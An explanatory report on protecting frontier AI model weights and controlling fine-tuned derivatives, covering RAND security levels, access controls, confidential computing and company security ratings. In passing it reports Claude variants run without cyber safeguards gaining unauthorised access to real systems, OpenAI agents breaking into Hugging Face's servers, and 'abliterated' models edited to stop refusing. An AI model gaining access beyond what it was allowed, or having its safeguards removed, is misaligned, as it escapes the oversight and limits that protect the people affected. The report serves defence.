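# Protecting AI model weights and controlling changes to fine-tuned copies

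## What model weights are and what changes when someone else holds them

Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns in training. The weights and the model's code are enough to run the model, so anyone who copies the weights has, for practical purposes, copied the model. Developers of the most capable ("frontier") models therefore try to keep outsiders from taking the weights. When they let customers or the public adapt a model, they also try to keep the adapted copies within safe limits. Banks, armed forces and software companies have decades of experience guarding critical files and managing changes to products already in use, and most proposals for protecting weights borrow from it.

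### A model as a file

A neural network consists of many simple units arranged in layers and linked by connections. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a weight as the strength of one of these connections. Training starts with arbitrary weights and adjusts them repeatedly to improve the network's outputs, which produces a very long list of numbers that no engineer wrote.

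Running the finished model, which engineers call inference, is arithmetic. The computer turns the user's text into numbers, multiplies them through the weights layer by layer, and picks a likely next fragment of text (a token), repeating this until the answer is complete. No step requires contact with the developer. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the research organisation RAND (2024) named only two other things a thief would need. One is computing power for inference, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words). The other is the architecture, the plan of how the layers fit together, which a thief might be able to infer from the structure of the weights. Training costs far more. RAND cites reported costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes the weights as the end product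 of all that investment, and warns that a thief could strip out the safeguards (whatever stops a model from giving harmful help) and redistribute the model at scale.

The size of the file is approximately the number of parameters (the weights and a few other learned numbers) times the bytes each one occupies. One trillion parameters at one byte each take up one terabyte. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) lists a 30-billion-parameter model from Alibaba at 56.9 gibibytes (about 61 gigabytes) with two bytes per parameter and 29.0 gibibytes (about 31 gigabytes) with one. These sizes are close to the calculated 60 and 30 gigabytes.

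Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, is much larger. Its model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters and a four-bit format. At half a byte per number, that would make 1.4 terabytes. The download is 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), partly because some layers use two bytes per number. RAND considers large files an advantage for the defender because large transfers are easier to notice or block. The advantage shrinks if the thief can compress the file before moving it.

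The hardware needed to run a model of this size is far beyond any laptop, but a company or government agency can buy or rent it. The chip maker NVIDIA (2026) tested its own version of Kimi K3 on a single group of eight B300 processors. After a download of about 1.6 terabytes, the model took about 18 minutes to start. A user wrote on Moonshot AI's download page that eight B300s are the practical minimum among NVIDIA's chips, and that sixteen are needed with the smaller B200.

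### One base model, many derivatives

Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a comparatively small dataset, such as a few thousand legal memos, to change its weights and therefore its behaviour. It costs far less than the original training. Fine-tuning that adjusts every weight produces a second file as large as the first.

An adapter stores a fine-tuned model's changes in a much smaller file than a full copy. The common kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), leaves a weight matrix W of the base model unchanged and trains two thin matrices, B and A. The model then uses W + BA in place of W. Suppose W has 7,168 rows and 7,168 columns, or about 51.4 million numbers. At a rank of 16, B is 7,168 by 16 and A is 16 by 7,168, so together they hold 229,376 numbers, less than 0.5% of W. People can therefore trade adapters as small files, but an adapter is unusable without its base model. Anyone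 who has both can also add them together and save the result as an ordinary full-size model.

Merging combines models that descend from the same base. The simplest method takes two fine-tuned versions, W₁ and W₂, and adds a share of each one's changes to the base, W: W + a(W₁ − W) + b(W₂ − W). This requires only the weight files, with no training data or training run. Compression reduces the memory or computation needed to run a model, either by storing each weight in fewer bits (quantization) or by deleting weights that matter little (pruning). A person can also edit selected weights directly, by calculation. All of these methods produce derivatives, which are models made from another model's weights. Distillation, which trains a new model on an existing model's answers, does not produce a derivative in this sense because it works without the existing model's weights.

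Kimi K3 shows how quickly versions of a model can multiply. Moonshot AI released the weights on 27 July 2026. On 14 August NVIDIA published a version converted to its own number format, using no further training data. Across six benchmarks, the largest drop from the original was 0.8 percentage points, and three scores rose slightly. AMD published another version, *Kimi K3 Quark MXFP4 AttnFP8*, compressed for its own processors. Both companies worked from the public files. Fine-tuning multiplies the count further. Ten fine-tuned versions at three levels of precision make thirty files, and merging them creates more.

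Other derivatives are made to remove safeguards. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* counted more than 8,000 entries on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, under the search term "abliterated", which describes a model edited so that it no longer refuses requests. The count probably includes many repackagings of the same edit. Even so, people can now use such a model without the skill needed to make one. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, points out that one capable team can remove a model's safeguards and re-release it for ordinary users to download. It adds that the largest models need so much computing power to serve and fine-tune that the danger there lies mainly with well-resourced actors.

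### Two bodies of established practice

Security engineers usually try to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of a critical asset. For weights, confidentiality means nobody copies them without permission. Integrity means nobody alters them without permission, for instance to plant a hidden behaviour, and availability means the model runs when its users need it. RAND's 2024 study covers only theft, and therefore only confidentiality.

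Almost every security plan uses two principles, least privilege and defence in depth. Least privilege gives each person and program only the access that the task requires. It suits weights because, as RAND observes, most uses of a model do not require free read access to the full weights. An employee who needs answers from the model does not need the file. Defence in depth places several barriers in a row so that one failure does not expose the weights.

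The other body of practice concerns products that have left the factory. Under change control, no change takes effect until somebody has requested, reviewed, tested, approved and recorded it. A signed update carries a cryptographic mark that lets the receiving machine verify who issued the update and that nobody has altered it since. Patching repairs a fault in products already in use, and a recall takes faulty products out of use. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) noted in August 2025 that patching quickly leaves attackers less time but is more likely to disrupt the organisation installing the patch, while thorough testing makes disruption less likely but gives attackers more time.

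These product controls depend on the maker being able to reach the product after it is sold. A phone checks for updates, and a car maker can trace many owners through registration records so that a dealer can replace a faulty part. A developer can't reach model weights on someone else's disk in this way unless that person chooses to allow it.

NIST's Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue of measures for protecting information systems, is the standard American reference for both bodies of practice. NIST calls these measures "controls" or "safeguards", though in AI "safeguards" usually has the narrower sense given above. The catalogue covers least privilege and control of configuration changes, and the August 2025 revision added an entry on finding the root cause of a failed update. No organisation applies all of it. NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* provides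 three starting sets of security controls, for systems whose failure would have a low, moderate or high impact.

An overlay is a list of adjustments to such a selection for a particular technology or community. It may be stricter or less strict than the baseline and can apply to many systems at once (NIST glossary, *overlay*). In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) used an overlay for a first draft of requirements at SL5, the top of RAND's five-step scale for protecting weights. They chose this form so that organisations already using the catalogue would see only what is new. The draft covers integrity and availability as well as theft, and concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and hardware. One of these measures, an example of defence in depth, is a physical limit on the bandwidth leaving the machines that hold the weights,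 meant to prevent their removal even if every other measure fails.

NIST is developing its own overlays in a project called *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2026). The project got that title in October 2026, after an executive order told federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". It lists model weights among the components the overlays will address. The most recent document on its page is a January 2026 discussion draft about predictive AI, one of five planned use cases. The planned overlay for AI developers is not there yet, so anyone applying the SP 800-53 catalogue to frontier weights today has to work from the SL5 draft or adapt the general controls themselves.

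### Who can change, watch or switch off the model

Custody means physical and technical possession of a copy. The cases below differ in who has it.

| Where the weights are | Who can change the model | Who can watch its use | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the developer | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| With a trusted host | The developer, through the host | The host, and the developer as far as their agreement allows | The host, on its own decision or the developer's request |
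| With the developer or host, while a customer fine-tunes through a service | The customer, within the service's limits, and the developer | The developer or host | The developer or host |
| With a thief | The thief, for the stolen copy | The thief | The thief |
| Published | Anyone, for their own copy | Each holder, for their own copy | Each holder, for their own copy; nobody for all copies |

A developer that keeps the weights and sells access to a hosted model controls both the model and access to it. When Anthropic found customers using its Claude models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, it banned and reported the accounts and used what it had learned to strengthen its safeguards. CBS News attributes this partly to Claude running on a closed system. A developer that hosts its model can also fix a fault for every user at once.

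When a trusted host, often a cloud company, runs a model, the developer decides what should happen to the model, but the host owns the machines. Contracts give the developer some protection, and hardware that keeps weights unreadable even to the machine's owner could give it more. However, Thiergart and colleagues find that current chips fall short of what SL5 requires, because memory isolation on NVIDIA's Blackwell processors still depends on a component of the host computer, and the vendors' threat models exclude physical attacks.

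When a customer fine-tunes a model through a provider's service, the customer sends training examples, the provider runs the training, and the customer uses the changed model without receiving its weights. Bengio and colleagues class this as a closed form of sharing, with OpenAI's GPT-5 as their example. The provider can still inspect the training examples, test the changed model and delete it. But the customer's choice of examples shapes how the weights change, and Tse and colleagues note that customers can use fine-tuning to override safeguards even in a hosted model.

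Someone who steals model weights takes a copy and leaves the original in place. The developer may not notice, and nothing it later does to its own copy affects the stolen one. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft as of December 2025. RAND counts at least one and arguably two cases in which a leading model leaked irreversibly, and cites press reports on models from Meta and the French company Mistral. The two statements are compatible because nobody broke in to get the leaked files. Both leaks came from people outside the company who had legitimate access, so a developer can evidently lose control of its weights by sharing a copy.

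A developer that publishes a model's weights deliberately gives up custody of them. Tse and colleagues call publication one-directional because a developer can open a closed model at any time but cannot close it again. Hugging Face and similar sites can take a model down, which deters casual users, but copies remain on private disks and anyone who holds one can upload it elsewhere. RAND concludes that securing particular copies of a model has no value once the model is public. Moonshot AI has published the weights of Kimi K3 and also sells access to the model as a hosted service. It can ban a customer from the service, but the customer can download the same weights and keep using the model.

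The holder of a model's weights gains control that the developer loses, and some of that control affects security. Users can keep sensitive data on their own machines, and researchers can examine the model's internals. After OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, Hugging Face used open-weight models for part of its investigation because the safeguards on leading closed models had misclassified its reverse engineering as an attack. In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights, arguing in part that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. CBS News reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disputed the claim that openness makes safeguards easier to develop and thought the opposite at least as likely. Neither side argues that a developer can recall weights after releasing them.

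Borrowed practices may not work for published weights because publication can't be undone. Tse and colleagues found that many procedures in an earlier framework for managing the risks of frontier models assume the developer can restrict access, monitor use or roll back a release. In their view, the developer's only remaining mitigation after publication is the safety training inside the weights, and its value depends on whether it survives further training by strangers. Their finding covers only one framework, and the list of established controls is far longer, so we still need to ask which of those controls work when the developer no longer has sole custody of the weights.

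## Choosing what to protect and how strongly

Before rewriting its access rules, a developer has to decide what to protect, from whom, and how strongly. Weights are the obvious asset, but Thiergart and colleagues also include the research and software that would let an adversary build a comparable model, the training data (which an attacker could poison) and the model's outputs (which a rival could use to train an imitation). RAND has extended its framework for weights to "algorithmic insights", meaning the techniques and design know-how behind AI progress, and gives them a separate five-level scale. It considers insights far harder to contain than weights because they are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. An engineer can remember how a model's layers fit together but can't memorise a terabyte of numbers. Ordinary file security is therefore more likely to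 work for weights than for most of the other assets.

### RAND's attackers and levels

The usual way to set a protection level comes from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, which draws on interviews with 32 experts, including 14 staff of frontier AI companies and six national security officials. The study sorts attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, by the people, time, money and existing access behind a single operation. It also lists 38 attack vectors, or routes to the weights, ranging from tricking an employee to a military takeover. A vector made the list if there was evidence of real-world use, if most experts who commented thought it likely to emerge, or if several experts vouched for non-public cases.

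RAND scored each attack vector for each attacker class, from 1 (up to a 20% chance of success) to 5 (more than 80%). Each security level is the protection needed against the attacker class with the same number.

| Attacker class | Rough size of one operation | Level meant to stop it | Vectors scored above 1 | Chance of exploiting a less secure copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1 | 10 | 20–40% |
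| OC2: professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2 | 15 | 20–40% |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with less money and far more access | SL3 | 29 | 40–60% |
| OC4: standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | SL4 | 37 | Over 80% |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | SL5 | 38 | Over 80% |

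The last column covers one attack vector, which RAND calls additional (less secure) copies of sensitive data. Suppose a researcher copies the weights to a test cluster for an experiment and forgets to delete them. An attacker can steal that copy without getting past the main store's protection, however strong it is. RAND estimates that even an amateur has a 20–40% chance of exploiting a weakness of this kind, and that a professional working alone does no better. The chance is roughly even for a crime syndicate or an insider, and more than 80% for a state agency running a routine operation.

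These percentages are for a single attempt against an average technology company with only SL1 protection. They cover one step towards the weights, so other barriers may remain. If ten attackers each have an independent 30% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. RAND believes the top cyber powers can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year across all their targets.

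RAND also uses the scores to assign defences to security levels. A defence against a given attack vector first appears at the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 on that vector. Defences against stray copies therefore start at SL1. Armed break-in scores 1, 1, 1, 2 and 4 across the five attacker classes, so defences against it start at SL4. Defences against military takeover appear only at SL5. RAND then adjusted the lists on expert advice, adding overlapping measures in case some fail.

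The steps between levels are uneven. The number of vectors rated above 1 nearly doubles between OC2 and OC3, from 15 to 29, because bribery, extortion and physical access to equipment become realistic. Starting at SL3, a developer has to treat its own staff as possible thieves. The definitions also become more cautious at higher levels. An SL3 system "can likely thwart" its attackers, but RAND requires only a plausible claim that an SL5 system would thwart most of its attackers.

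RAND calls the scores a "center of mass" of opinion, not a calculated average. The experts agreed much more about OC1 to OC3 than about state attackers, and RAND suspects that its estimates are too low because most state operations never become public. The scores are also becoming outdated. In 2024 RAND gave even OC5 attackers only a 40–60% chance of breaking the encryption or authentication in an access control system. According to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, the US National Security Agency in December 2026 called recent discoveries by AI companies a "significant threat" to encryption, though a joint statement with other officials described the risk as neither immediate nor widespread. Because RAND defines a level by the attacker it stops, a system can fall from SL3 to SL2 as attackers improve, even if its configuration stays the same.

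### Control sets for SL3 and SL5

A security level is a goal, so a security team also needs a list of steps for reaching it. At the launch of its study, RAND (2024) named seven priorities, including keeping all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems and setting up programmes against insider threats. Companies had not widely adopted any of the seven, though RAND thought all of them were feasible within a year.

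RAND published the full list for SL3 in August 2026. *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* sets out 262 controls adapted from NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue. The controls address 31 "high-feasibility" attack vectors, and RAND expects an organisation to be able to introduce them step by step within six to 12 months. The 2024 scores would have given 29 vectors for this class of attacker, so RAND has either revised some scores or used a different cut-off. Most of the work consists of adapting a general catalogue, which is good evidence that established security practice, such as that of banks and defence contractors, carries over to weights at this level.

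The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues, as updated in June 2026, has 43 controls in ten families. It is an overlay that lists only additions to other controls, so the smaller number doesn't make it a lighter standard. It assumes an OC5 attacker, and its main use case is a laboratory close to fully automating AI research. Thiergart and colleagues argue that, at that point, a model is worth more for the research it does inside the company than as a product sold to customers, and that foreign states have a strong motive to steal or sabotage it.

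The draft puts buildings and hardware first because a company can't add them at short notice. Security features in AI chips take years to develop, and a customer that waits until a chip is finished can no longer influence its design. The task force behind the draft wants developers, by 2028 or 2029, to be able to switch on SL5 within six months of deciding to. The draft leaves open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help. This gap matters because an employer's background checks can't draw on what an intelligence service knows.

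SL5 may be achievable sooner for facilities that only run finished models. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concludes that companies could build such facilities today with proven technology. They would use "data diodes", which let data pass in only one direction, and mathematically checked communication protocols. They would have limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, where those limits are tolerable. They would be a poor fit for a research team, whose software changes constantly.

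### An inventory for an imagined developer

Security levels apply to systems, and a single model soon exists in many forms on many systems. One of these forms is the checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved at a particular stage of training. A developer that has trained a model with one trillion parameters and decided that it needs SL3 might have the following inventory.

| Item | Level | Reason |
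|---|---|---|
| Base checkpoint, saved before safety training | SL3 | It has most of the capability and no safeguards to remove |
| Safety-trained checkpoint | SL3 | A thief can train the safeguards away |
| Helpful-only variant, trained to follow instructions without refusing | SL3 at least, with very few permitted users | It is dangerous to query as well as to steal |
| Compressed copies | SL3, unless tests show a large loss of dangerous capability | They do nearly the same work from a smaller file |
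| Copies at cloud partners | SL3, checked at the partner's site | A thief needs only one copy |
| Adapters | Often lower for secrecy; SL3 for integrity | An adapter is useless alone, but an altered one changes the running model |

The sensible default is for every full-size derivative to inherit the base model's protection level, and for anyone who wants a lower level to produce test results that justify it. Government secrecy rules offer a precedent, since an official who copies classified material into a new document normally has to give that document the same classification. Although a careful summary can leave the secret out, fine-tuning usually can't, because the tuned copy keeps most of what the base model learned.

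The safety-trained checkpoint is the most likely to get weaker protection than it needs, because it refuses dangerous requests and so looks safer than the base model. But those refusals protect only against users who can do no more than send it text. A thief who has the file can remove them.

Helpful-only variants are a normal part of safety work, because testers need to know what a model can do when it isn't refusing. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) assesses a version of Claude Opus 4.6 with reduced refusals and a separate version for government. Such a variant can do damage even if no one takes a copy. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic had intentionally run the models without cyber safeguards for an evaluation, and a misconfiguration in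 an outside evaluator's environment let them reach the internet. Protecting the weights would not have prevented this, so a helpful-only variant also needs limits on who may run it and what it can connect to.

Compressing a model makes it easier to steal. Storing the imagined model at four bits per parameter instead of 16 lets a thief transfer it over the same connection in a quarter of the time. Compression may barely reduce performance, as NVIDIA's conversion of Kimi K3 showed, so the version a team compresses to lower serving costs is also the one most worth stealing.

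Adapters are the only item that often needs less secrecy. If the base model stays secret, a thief can't use a stolen adapter that makes the model write in a company's house style. But if anyone can download the base model, the adapter may be the only part the thief lacks, so the developer has to decide how strongly to protect it based on what the two can do together. An adapter already merged into its base needs the same protection as the base model.

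Distilled models are not derivatives, but they need a judgement of their own because a good one may reproduce much of the original's capability.

For secrecy, the whole family is only as well protected as its weakest full copy. If five copies are protected at SL3 and one at SL2, the family's protection is SL2. The developer therefore has a reason to delete old checkpoints and refuse requests for additional copies, and an accurate inventory is itself a security measure. The inventory covers only copies that the developer holds or has placed with someone, so the table leaves out derivatives that strangers make from published weights.

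### Where the leading companies stand

In early December 2026 the Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that security assessments placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. According to Daily Sabah, Reuters could not verify the report. Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied both companies' practices, told the Financial Times that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026). Rosen considers that well below the level needed to defend against a state like China.

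ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) includes replies from both companies. Anthropic agreed that countering advanced state-backed attackers needs more investment and said protecting the most powerful models is a matter of national security that requires government and industry to work together. OpenAI said model security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools. Neither company disputed the rating in the replies ProtoThema reported.

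Anthropic had already conceded much of this. According to The Free Press Journal, the company acknowledged in its August 2026 risk report that its measures were insufficient against sophisticated insiders and state-backed hackers using advanced techniques, and added that no leading developer had reached the required level. Cybersecurity prompted more of the changes in that report than any other subject, and the appendix on weight security was among the parts affected, according to rud.is (2026). Anthropic's published admission makes the rating more credible, since an unverified rating from two unnamed people would be weak evidence by itself.

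Anthropic's public commitments use their own scale, which is easy to confuse with RAND's. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets out what protection a model needs as its capabilities grow, and "ASL-3" (AI Safety Level 3) is the stricter of two sets of protections that the company described in February. Under the 2025 wording of the ASL-3 security standard, Anthropic promised to be highly protected against most attempts at theft by criminal groups, terrorists, corporate espionage teams and ordinary employees, and by state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. The standard excluded "sophisticated insiders", meaning anyone who has persistent access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. RAND's OC3 class includes insiders with significant access, such as a senior member of the research team. A company could therefore meet ASL-3 as then written and still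 fall short of RAND's SL3.

The exclusion led to a public dispute. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that a company's weights are no more secure than the cloud providers that host them. Anthropic had promised to withstand corporate espionage teams, and the post took this to include teams at the cloud providers, whose staff run the machines. It concluded that Anthropic was unlikely to withstand them and was therefore probably violating its policy.

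An Anthropic employee replied that the policy excluded this threat, citing a May 2025 update. In the employee's reading, the policy covers people at a partner company who can physically reach the machines but have no authorised access to the weights, and Anthropic is, as far as the employee knew, highly protected against them. It excludes people with authorised access. The employee did not think that thousands of people at partner companies had such access. The critic answered that authorisation was irrelevant because the policy's definition depends on access to systems that process weights. Estimates of that group in the discussion ranged from perhaps tens of people to 2,000–3,000, depending on how the policy was read. Another commenter doubted that any company could exclude insiders and still claim protection from organised crime, since a criminal group can hijack an insider's account.

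This last objection is hard to answer because an attacker who is in scope can use the access of someone who is out of scope. On the main dispute, the critic is right that a host's weaknesses limit the security of the weights it holds, unless the hardware can keep the weights unreadable even to the host. Whether Anthropic broke its promise depends on how well its controls work against a partner's staff, and neither side offered public evidence of this.

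Version 3.0 of the policy, issued in early 2026, keeps the ASL-3 measures for Anthropic and adds recommendations for the whole industry. According to the commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, these recommendations name RAND's SL4 and cover insiders up to and including the chief executive. Thezvi also points out that if the industry needs SL4 to be safe, then by Anthropic's own account anything less at Anthropic is presumably not enough.

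### Legal duties and lessons from other industries

Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the laboratories "should frankly be required to do a lot more". Existing law requires fairly little. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders and outsiders. The law lets each developer choose the level of protection. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also relies on published frameworks.

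The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but signing it is one way for developers to show that they meet the cybersecurity duty in the EU's AI Act. The code comes closer to RAND's method because signatories must name the kinds of attacker they intend to withstand, including insiders and non-state outsiders, and choose measures to match. They must keep those measures in place until they publish or securely delete the weights. The code exempts a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download, because a thief would gain little.

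Other dangerous industries have had to meet common security standards for much longer. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) compared seven American regimes in fields such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. The bodies that set up these regimes had concluded that market forces alone would not produce adequate protection. Mitch and colleagues found that success depended on four elements: a capable body in charge, clear security requirements, a way of checking compliance, and penalties or lost benefits for firms that fall short. Where one was weak, fewer firms complied and security gaps were more common. On this measure SB 53 has an obvious weakness, because a regulator can check whether a company follows its own framework but cannot hold it to a common standard.

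The same authors compared four options for AI security. Government-enforced standards would be the strictest and have the best chance against state attackers, but would cost companies the most. Making security a condition of federal contracts would reach only developers that want the contracts. An industry certification scheme would cost less and probably be less strict. Voluntary cooperation would impose no burden and leave protection uneven, but it could still give developers access to government penetration testing and staff vetting. Thiergart and colleagues suspect private companies can't vet staff well enough alone, so some government involvement may be necessary at SL5 whichever option a country chooses.

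### The cost in research speed

Rosen proposed that the two companies isolate their systems from outside networks, tighten control of suppliers and restrict employees' access to sensitive information. Each of these measures can slow research. For example, an engineer may have to wait for approval to use a checkpoint, and a team on an isolated network can't quickly install a new software library. The first company to adopt the measures may fall behind a rival that doesn't, which is an argument for imposing them on every company at once.

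SL3 is much less demanding than SL5. RAND estimates that the SL3 controls would take six to 12 months. That is a large but ordinary security programme, and a company that already trains models worth billions has little excuse for stopping short of it. The SL5 rules also constrain how developers train models. In their draft, Thiergart and colleagues require each enclave (the isolated zone that holds the weights) to sit in a single facility, and any transfer too large for the enclave's egress limit to travel on encrypted physical media. Developers that spread one training run across several sites might have to carry updates between them once a day, or give up the practice. Thiergart and colleagues concede that such training may be infeasible under these rules and ask for better ideas. They also require a team to test and sign all code before it runs inside an enclave, which would burden researchers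 who rewrite their experiments many times a day.

Security and research speed conflict most in the draft's main use case, a laboratory close to automating its own research, because that is when a month's delay and a theft would each do the most damage. A developer can reduce this conflict by keeping few assets at the highest level and leaving most research outside the enclaves, as the draft proposes. It can also order the buildings and chips before it needs them, which slows research far less than rebuilding a facility in the middle of a training run.

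## Restricting who can read, copy and run the weights

Under least privilege, employees who only need a model's answers have no access to the weight file. Researchers who fine-tune the model need a program that reads and updates the weights, but they don't need a copy of the file either. Only the few people who move checkpoints between systems need a copy.

### Fewer copies and fewer people

RAND's table of recommended controls includes role-based access to weights, which ties permissions to a person's job. Hospitals and banks use the same rule, so a clerk who changes department loses the old permissions. The table also recommends storing weights on secure servers, never on local devices, and backing them up regularly. Each backup is another copy that could be stolen, but a finished checkpoint never changes, so one or two backups with the same protection as the original should be enough.

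Anthropic's February 2026 risk report describes cloud settings that stop anyone from writing weights to storage outside the company's security perimeter. Only approved company devices can log in to systems that contain weights, and holders of privileged cloud accounts have to log in again every hour. The company also rejects sensitive operations from unapproved network locations, even with valid credentials, to keep a thief from using a stolen login on their own machines. These restrictions are less convenient for researchers, who can't copy a checkpoint to whichever cluster is free.

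### Two-person approval

Dual authorization, control AC-3(2) in NIST's catalogue, requires two people to approve an action. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a version for model weights. An employee who needs access authenticates with a physical security key, gives a reason and gets a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. A thief who takes over one account should therefore be able only to request access.

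Thiergart and colleagues would require at least one of the two people to be a weight custodian with the highest clearance. They suggest enforcing the rule with approval software or with a cryptographic secret divided between people. Dividing the secret is stronger, because an administrator may override approval software but can't decrypt a file with half a key.

NIST cautions that waiting for a second person to approve an action can be dangerous in an emergency. This matters less for weights than for a power station, since nobody has to read the file to shut a model down. A bigger worry is that an approver who sees only honest requests may stop reading them. Anthropic found something similar when employees reviewed commands proposed by its coding agent, Claude Code. The review appeared weak against even simply disguised harmful commands, probably because almost all the commands were harmless.

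### Permitted programs and signed code

Under a permit-by-exception policy, or allowlisting (CM-7(5) in the catalogue), a computer runs only the programs on an approved list. The policy suits machines that do one job for years, such as cash registers. Anthropic's 2025 controls applied it to employees' devices, where the company expected it to block less sophisticated malware. Thiergart and colleagues apply it to the enclaves that hold the weights.

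A language interpreter such as Python weakens any allowlist that includes it, because it will run whatever script a person types. Thiergart and colleagues' draft therefore bans interactive coding inside enclaves. The ban would most affect people who study a model's internal workings, because they need direct access to the weights and often change their code one line at a time. Outside the enclaves, the draft lets researchers and AI models run experiments in confined environments without a full human review of the code.

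Phones check signatures to reject altered apps, and the same check can confirm that a program is the one reviewers approved. Anthropic requires signatures on changes to the code repositories that contain weights and security infrastructure, and extra reviews for some of those changes. Thiergart and colleagues want the AI chip itself to verify everything it runs, including the small programs that carry out single operations such as matrix multiplication.

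A valid signature shows only that someone with a signing key accepted the code, so the protection depends on how well the code was reviewed before it was signed. Anthropic reduces delays by having Claude help review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files. Thiergart and colleagues warn that attackers may write code designed to fool AI reviewers, which is a good reason for people to keep carefully reviewing any code that can access the weights.

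### Encryption and custody of the keys

A thief who steals an encrypted disk can't read the weights on it without the key. In its table, RAND recommends encrypting weights both in storage and in transit. But no one can run a large model on encrypted weights at a practical speed, so the weights have to be readable somewhere while the model runs, and anyone who obtains the key can read them.

On an ordinary server, the host (the main processor, its memory and its operating system) decrypts the weights and passes them to the accelerator. An administrator of the host, or an intruder with the same powers, can copy them on the way. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this by keeping the readable weights away from the host. The design that Thiergart and colleagues want works roughly as follows:

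1. The manufacturer builds a secret identity key into each accelerator, in a store that the host can't read. The key and the circuits that guard it form the hardware root of trust.
2. When the accelerator starts, it accepts only firmware (its built-in software) that the manufacturer has signed. It records a cryptographic fingerprint of what it has loaded.
3. The accelerator signs the fingerprints and sends them to the server that holds the decryption key. This step is called attestation. The server checks that the signature comes from a genuine chip and that the fingerprints match an approved configuration.
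4. If both checks succeed, the server releases the key in a form that only that accelerator can open. If either fails, the weights stay encrypted.
5. The host passes along the encrypted weights. The accelerator blocks the host from the relevant memory, decrypts the weights and runs the model. It encrypts sensitive data again before the host regains access.

When a model runs across many accelerators, they must also authenticate one another and encrypt the traffic between them. With these protections, a developer could keep its keys even when a cloud company owns the machines, and the cloud company's administrators would see only encrypted files. But attestation can't reveal an undiscovered flaw in approved firmware, because the flawed firmware's fingerprint matches the approved one.

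Commercial chips don't yet meet this design. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips rely on a protected area of the host's processor both to verify code and to isolate memory, according to Thiergart and colleagues, so an attacker who breaks into that area may be able to defeat the Blackwell chip's protection too. Vendors' guarantees also exclude physical attacks, so they don't cover a state agent who gets into a data centre with tools and has some time alone with the machines.

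Signing code also doesn't stop a compromised host from arranging harmless, properly signed operations so that together they send weights out. Thiergart and colleagues see two promising remedies. One is Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that excludes the host processor from the trusted part of the system and uses firmware to check the order of operations. The other is for the developer to combine many operations into larger programs and verify that these can't leak data. The second approach needs no help from the chip maker but may make the software harder to build. It is still unclear whether either is practical for training, fine-tuning and interpretability research.

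It is also unclear whether newer hardware closes these gaps. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether suitable accelerators will arrive in time, and a "confidential computing" label on a new chip doesn't establish that it is suitable. A buyer has to check whether the accelerator controls its own memory isolation and whether the vendor's guarantee covers physical attacks. The draft tells developers to test a sample of chips before accepting them, to confirm that the host can't read protected memory and that the chips reject unsigned firmware.

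On 2 December 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned that adversaries already collect encrypted data to decrypt later, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. The warning gives developers another reason to check how their machines agree on encryption keys, since that exchange is usually the exposed part of a transfer. The US government's quantum-resistant algorithms, as presented by Stern (2026), include the established AES-256 cipher for encrypting data and a newer method, ML-KEM-1024, for agreeing on keys. A spy who records a transfer of weights made with an older key exchange might be able to read the file years from now. The weights may have lost their commercial value by then, but a model that can help someone build a weapon will still be dangerous after better models appear.

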